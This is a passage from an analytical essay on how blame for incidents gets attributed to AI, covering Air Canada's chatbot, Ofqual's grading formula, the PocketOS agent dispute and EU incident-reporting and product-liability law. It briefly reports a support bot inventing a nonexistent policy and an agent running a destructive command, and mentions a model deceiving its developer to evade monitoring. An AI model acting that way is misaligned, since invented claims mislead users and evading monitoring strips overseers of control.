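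Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about what kind of chatbot it used, so the decision does not establish whether the chatbot used AI in the modern sense. The tribunal did not need to know, because the airline was responsible for everything on its website and could not avoid liability by blaming the software.

Cursor had a better reason to blame a bot in 2025, when its customer support told users about a restrictive policy that did not exist. Fortune reports that co-founder Michael Truell attributed this to an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and apologised. Some users had already cancelled their subscriptions over the supposed policy. The AI explanation was true and less damaging than letting customers believe Cursor had chosen the rule.

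Politicians can use the same explanation for a policy that people did choose. When the British government cancelled school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical formula to calculate A-level grades, which universities use to select students. For most subjects at each school, the formula estimated a spread of grades from the school's recent results and its pupils' earlier attainment. It then assigned those grades according to the teachers' ranking of the pupils. An able pupil at a school with poor past results could therefore receive a low grade even if the teacher thought the pupil deserved a higher one.

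Almost 40% of the grades were lower than teachers had proposed. After protests, the government let pupils use their teachers' grades if those were higher. On 26 August, Prime Minister Boris Johnson told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results.

Officials had designed the formula to keep national results close to those of earlier years, as the Education Secretary, Gavin Williamson, had directed in March. It was not AI and had not changed on its own. The aim was defensible, because teachers tend to predict generously and results rose sharply once their grades counted. But the aim and the method, both chosen by people, caused the unfairness to individual pupils. Johnson's phrase drew attention away from ministers. The head of Ofqual had resigned the day before his remark, and the government removed the education department's most senior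 civil servant on the day he made it, while Williamson kept his post for another year.

### When blaming the AI pays

Blaming AI is most attractive when another firm built it, because the damage to the product's reputation then falls on that firm. It is also more attractive when the public already distrusts such systems. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, and a post about a badly stored token would hardly have reached that many people. An AI explanation can also spare a particular person blame, as the next table shows.

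| Who blamed the software | Who had built it | Whose decisions received less attention | How far the explanation held |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Anysphere and Anthropic | Whoever stored the token | Partly, and Crane later admitted a mistake |
| Railway | Anysphere and Anthropic | Railway's designers and support staff | Partly, and Railway changed its own service |
| Air Canada | Not disclosed | Staff responsible for the website | The tribunal rejected it |
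| Boris Johnson | Ofqual | Ministers who set the aim | Ofqual's published method contradicted it |

Johnson's case shows that a government can blame its own system, not just an outside vendor's, if the person speaking is far enough removed from the people who designed it.

An operator that blames the AI gains mainly in reputation, because standard AI contracts let it recover little from the vendor. If its insurance excludes AI-related losses, it might do better to blame the hosting firm or say as little as possible.

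These cases show that incentives do not always favour conventional causes. Companies more often seem to favour a cause that is someone else's responsibility. Firms that built the AI and regulators that approved it therefore have reason to prefer a conventional explanation, while many of the firms' customers have reason to blame the AI. When a vendor blames its user and the user blames the AI, each claim serves the party making it, so neither should carry much weight without the logs.

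Even if the opposite biases balance, the public record will still be inaccurate. If 20 incidents a year involve AI, and investigators miss 10 of them while operators wrongly blame AI for 10 others, the total will be correct but half the entries will be wrong. False accusations may be easier to correct, because the accused vendor has a motive to answer them and some of the evidence it needs, while nobody has much reason to challenge a false report of a failed disk. But vendors do not always answer. Cursor could have checked whether anyone at PocketOS had approved the command, but arguing in public with a customer who had just lost his data might have harmed it more than the accusation did.

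## European Union rules on reporting incidents and proving cause

In the PocketOS dispute, it was unclear whether anybody at the company had approved the agent's command. Two European Union laws are meant to get this kind of evidence from the firms that hold it. Article 73 of the AI Act requires vendors of certain AI systems to report serious incidents to a public authority. The new Product Liability Directive helps injured people obtain a vendor's records through the courts and makes it risky for the vendor to withhold them.

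### Which systems Article 73 covers, and from when

Article 73 applies to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. In infrastructure, these are safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes them as components whose failure could endanger people's lives and health. A recital to the original Act gives water pressure monitoring as an example.

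The EU narrowed this category in July 2026. The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes systems used solely for purposes such as efficiency, automation or "performance optimisation", unless their failure would endanger health and safety. According to the recitals in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the vendor determines a system's intended purpose. A vendor could therefore market a pump controller as an energy-saving tool. The controller should still count as high-risk if a bad command could burst a water main, but somebody would have to challenge the vendor's description, and that might happen only after an accident.

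AI in cars and aircraft falls under separate laws, so Article 73 would not cover a European equivalent of the Cruise crash.

The amendments also delayed the rules, and sources disagree about when the reporting duty begins. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that Article 73 itself applies from 2 August 2026. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and other listed uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Only the later dates matter in practice, because the EU also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and Article 73 covers no systems until those rules apply.

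Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a vendor that sells its first controller in November 2027 could keep selling the same design for years without having to report its failures. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those sold to municipal water departments, must comply by 2 August 2030.

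### The vendor's own finding triggers the duty

The Act calls the vendor a "provider" and the operator a "deployer". It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
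- serious harm to property or the environment

The vendor must report a serious infrastructure disruption within 2 days of learning of it, a death within 10 days and most other incidents within 15 days. It doesn't have to report near misses. Sidhu and colleagues contrast this exclusion with California's law on the most advanced models, which covers some events before anyone is hurt, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring.

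Within those limits, the vendor must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, describes the deadlines as starting once the vendor has made that finding. The Act's outer limits run from the day the vendor learns of the serious incident. But an event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm, so a vendor that sincerely believes a faulty valve caused the harm will not think those limits have started to run.

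Whether a vendor has to report therefore depends on its own attribution of the incident. The American crash-reporting order for cars avoids this problem by basing the duty to report on whether the system was in use, regardless of what caused the crash. Article 73 comes closer to that approach when somebody dies, because a suspected causal link between the system and the death is then enough to require a report.

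The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (September 2025) treats an AI failure as causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. Latvijas Banka still lists the guidance as a draft after the 2026 amendments.

If "probably" means a chance above 50%, many incidents that AI helped cause could go unreported. Suppose vendors examine 100 outages and correctly estimate that each had a 40% chance of having the AI as a necessary cause. The AI would have been a necessary cause of about 40 of them, but the vendors would not have to report any. The draft also uses "reasonably likely", which a stricter authority could read as a lower threshold.

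The draft also excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users". Amazon gave a similar explanation for its December 2025 outage, which it blamed on "user error". Vendors must still report incidents caused by misuse they could reasonably have foreseen. AWS warns customers against giving an agent too many permissions, so it would be hard to call that mistake unexpected. But the vendor makes that judgement first, and an authority that never receives a report may not know there is anything to review.

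The penalties give vendors only a modest reason to report in doubtful cases. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching provisions on a fixed list. The list includes the operator's duties but not the vendor's duty to report under Article 73, so the penalty for not reporting depends mostly on national law.

### What limits the vendor's discretion

The strongest limit is that indirect causes count. In one of the draft's examples, an AI system misreads a medical image and a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis. The vendor must still report the incident. The same reasoning would apply if a grid engineer followed a bad recommendation from an AI system, whereas an American utility could record that incident simply as "operator action(s)".

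The draft also counts misclassifications and unexpected behaviour as incidents, so a vendor could not avoid reporting just by showing that its software ran as designed. Cruise's software, for example, ran as designed when it mistook a frontal collision for a side impact.

Operators must also report serious incidents they identify, first to the vendor and then to the authorities, which the European Commission interprets as a duty to do so within 24 hours. If the vendor does not answer within 24 hours, the operator takes over the vendor's reporting duties. The authorities may therefore hear from a party whose interests differ from the vendor's. But an operator has little reason to report an incident if doing so would reveal its own poor supervision or void its insurance, and it can also decide that the AI was not involved.

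The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Vendors and operators must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The police and lawyers in the Key Largo case needed more than five years to recover Tesla's collision snapshot, so six months may be too short for a disputed accident. Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on input from 23 experts, note that the Act does not specify how to log an agent's use of tools, changes to its memory or tasks it delegates to other agents. A company could therefore comply and still lack the record that explains why an agent acted.

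After reporting an incident, the vendor must investigate it. The vendor must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Under the draft, such alterations may include software updates, configuration changes and modified log files. This requirement would help with the problem Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe, in which the vendor has replaced the model before the regulator can test it.

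The vendor only has to inform the authority before making the change, so it can still repair a dangerous fault quickly. A more serious weakness is that the Act places this rule among the steps that follow a report. A vendor that has decided its system was not involved could argue that the rule doesn't apply and update the model as usual.

### A water outage with two causes

Suppose a city's water utility runs an AI pressure controller that its vendor first sold in January 2028. At 8:00 a.m. on Monday 6 March 2028, a valve sticks half shut and the pressure beyond it falls. The controller wrongly classifies this as a surge in demand, speeds up the pumps and bursts a main, and 40,000 homes lose water for three days. The stuck valve alone would have cut off 2,000 homes for an afternoon, but the controller would not have made its error if the valve had worked.

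The valve's failure and the controller's failure both contributed to the outage. The controller is still a cause under the draft's test, because an outage of this size would not have happened without its failure.

The utility's first reports fall under two other laws. The Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive covers disruptions of essential services whatever their cause, and the NIS2 Directive covers incidents affecting networks and information systems. If both apply to the utility, and it learns of the outage at once, its deadlines are:

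| Deadline | Report |
|---|---|
| 8:00 a.m., Tuesday 7 March | First notification under CER and early warning under NIS2 |
| 8:00 a.m., Thursday 9 March | Fuller notification under NIS2 |
| About 9 April | Final report under NIS2, a month after the fuller notification |

Under NIS2, the utility must report the incident's probable root cause, and it could truthfully answer "valve failure". It might even conclude that NIS2 doesn't apply, since a stuck valve is not a computer problem. Neither law specifically requires reporting whether an AI system was in use.

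It is less clear what vendors must report. Under Article 73, vendors already subject to equivalent EU reporting duties have to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The draft guidance applies this limit to high-risk AI in water, power and the other listed sectors generally, because NIS2 and CER cover those sectors. But those laws often bind the utility and not the firm that sold it the software. Under another part of the draft, vendors should treat an irreversible outage reported under NIS2 as a serious incident under the AI Act too, which is hard to reconcile with the limit.

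The next table shows how much depends on the reading. It assumes that the vendor accepts that its controller contributed.

| Outcome | Vendor's deadline if it has no equivalent duty | Vendor's deadline under the draft's sector-wide limit |
|---|---|---|
| Water returns after three days with no lasting damage | No report | No report |
| The surge destroys a pumping station that will take years to replace | 2 days | No report |
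| A hospital patient dies because of the outage | 10 days | No report |
| The controller systematically cut off poorer districts first | 15 days | 15 days |

The disruption in the first row needs no report because it is reversible. The draft's examples of irreversible disruption include lost records that nobody can reconstruct and a substation that takes years to replace. By that standard, a national blackout might not qualify if the power returned the next day. If the vendor is unsure whether the damage is permanent, it should still file an initial report within two days under the draft.

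Under the sector-wide reading, the Act's shortest deadline would rarely apply to the infrastructure it seems designed for. The vendor would have to report a discriminatory outage but not an ordinary one that killed somebody. The utility would still report the ordinary outage under CER, but the authority receiving the report might not know to ask about the controller.

If the controller used another firm's general-purpose model, that firm might have a separate duty to report to the EU's AI Office, but only if its model is among the most powerful. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the deadlines in the Commission's template for these firms also apply when there is a "reasonable suspicion" that the model caused an infrastructure disruption or a death. For infrastructure, this test is easier to meet than Article 73's "reasonable likelihood".

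### When a vendor withholds evidence in court

Reporting rules help an authority find incidents, but an injured person still has to prove what happened. The Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes this easier for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The manufacturer of a defective product is liable even if it was not careless, but the claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

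Claimants who present enough facts to make their case plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The manufacturer may try to rebut the presumption, but that could be difficult without the missing records.

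Suppose that the burst main floods 50 homes and causes €25,000 of damage to each, a total of €1.25 million. The residents have a 30% chance of winning without the controller's logs and a 60% chance with them, so withholding the logs would save the vendor an expected €375,000. If the presumption raises the residents' chance to 80% when the vendor withholds the logs, withholding them would cost the vendor an expected €250,000 more than disclosing them. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how the presumption can give the vendor a financial reason to disclose the logs instead of withholding them.

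The presumption is less useful if the logs no longer exist, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the manufacturer's disposal. But a court must also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The Directive's recitals say this should include products that lack a legally required means of logging. Once the AI Act's logging rules apply, a vendor that sells a high-risk system without logs could be worse off in court than one whose logs contain unfavorable evidence. A vendor that lawfully deletes logs after six months would probably not face this presumption.

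Under the Directive, if a product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both, the court can presume them, but the claimant must still show that they are likely. According to the recitals, people suing over an AI system should not have to explain its particular characteristics.

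These rules would help the residents against a vendor that merely blamed the valve. The Directive also prevents manufacturers from paying an injured person less because someone else contributed to the damage. If the controller was defective, the utility's poor maintenance would not reduce the residents' compensation, although the vendor could try to recover part of it from the utility. In the Key Largo case, Tesla owed only its third of the compensation. Under the European rule, a manufacturer in its position would owe the bystanders all of it, though the Directive does not provide for punitive damages.

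A vendor therefore gains less by blaming the operator in a European claim of this kind, but it still benefits from showing that its product was not defective.

### Losses outside the Directive

The Directive provides compensation only to individuals, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes or purely financial losses.

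The Directive would not cover most of the cost of an outage. Suppose that, in addition to the €1.25 million of damage to homes, the utility spends €3 million on repairs and local businesses lose €8 million in sales. The Directive would cover about 10% of the €12.25 million total. Residents who only went without water for three days would receive nothing under it. The utility would have to seek compensation under its contract with the vendor, subject to any liability cap, and the businesses would have to rely on other national laws.

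The disclosure rule also applies only between the parties to the case. If the utility holds the controller's logs and the residents sue only the vendor, the residents will need some other national procedure to obtain the logs. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to help people get evidence about high-risk AI in claims based on fault, including claims against operators, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

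Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Product Liability Directive into national law. If a state misses the deadline, its residents could not rely directly on the Directive against a private vendor, although judges would have to interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible. Products placed on the market before the deadline remain under the 1985 rules, which contain neither the disclosure duty nor the new presumptions.

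### How European aviation protects people who report

Both laws place duties mainly on the company, but an employee is often the first to know what happened. Regulation 376/2014, which governs occurrence reporting in European civil aviation, also requires pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and certain other staff to report listed safety events within 72 hours. Their employer then normally has another 72 hours to pass the report to the authority.

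An event that endangered an aircraft, or could have, triggers reporting whatever its cause. A mechanic who finds an unexplained sensor fault can report it before anyone has decided whether software was involved. If the employer identifies a safety risk, it must send preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days and should normally send the final results within three months.

The Regulation also protects people who report honest mistakes. Employers may not punish staff because of what they report, and states must generally not bring proceedings over unintentional breaches that they learned of only through a report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. Authorities may not use the reports to attribute blame or liability.

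The AI Act has no close equivalent for an engineer who gave an agent too much access. It extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, which could help an employee who knows that a company has hidden an incident. But admitting one's own mistake is different from reporting someone else's breach, and the Amazon engineer who was using Kiro has never spoken publicly.

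Under aviation's approach, reports go into a confidential European database, so passengers and injured people generally cannot read them. The approach also works best where staff trust the authority and their employer, and a new law cannot create that trust by itself. An AI reporting system could copy aviation's protection for individuals while still requiring companies to preserve logs for the courts.

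### Over-reporting, cost and defensive records

Companies object that they can't tell which incidents they must report. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes broad industry criticism of vague or undefined terms in the Act. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* asks how different people could judge uniformly when an incident becomes "serious", since that judgement triggers the whole procedure. Given the same facts, a cautious vendor might report everything and another vendor nothing.

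The Commission is also concerned about over-reporting. Its draft requires reports of fundamental rights breaches only when they are significant and large-scale, partly to avoid reports that need no action. A rule that required a report whenever AI was in use, whether or not it caused the incident, would produce many more reports, most of them about incidents in which the AI was irrelevant.

That may still be manageable if the reports are short. Suppose that 1,000 serious outages a year occur at utilities with AI controllers, and that the AI contributed to 20. Reporting every outage would produce 50 reports for each relevant one. If each report took two hours to prepare, the total would be 2,000 hours a year, roughly the work of one full-time employee for the whole industry. Investigating all 1,000 outages would take far more time, so the authority would have to choose which to examine, but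 it could choose from all of them rather than only those in which vendors had already accepted a link to the AI.

Overlapping laws may be the larger burden. One failure could require reports under the AI Act, NIS2, CER and data-protection law, with different deadlines and recipients. The Commission has promised to explain later how some of these duties interact. According to the July amendments, late technical standards and slow national preparations made compliance more burdensome than expected. The delay gives small vendors time to prepare but leaves incidents unreported in the meantime.

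Reporting duties could also make companies more guarded about what they record. In *Addressing AI Harms Is Not Just an Ethics Problem*, Wallace and Burnett suggest that companies "centralize the recording function where counsel can apply proper protections". They also recommend limiting how long companies keep the material they generate when using AI tools to analyse an incident. This advice resembles the practice that Woods and colleagues found among American lawyers after cyberattacks. It also promotes the product of Burnett's company, RadarFirst, which sells incident-management software.

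Wallace and Burnett recommend that companies preserve prompts, outputs, model versions and logs while the information is fresh, and record why they decided that an incident was or was not reportable. On their template, the company states whether the AI caused the harm, contributed to it, amplified it, failed to prevent it or was merely present. A vendor that filled in this form for the water outage would find it hard to write only "valve failure". An authority that obtained the form could compare the vendor's reasons with the logs, if it asked before the six months ran out.
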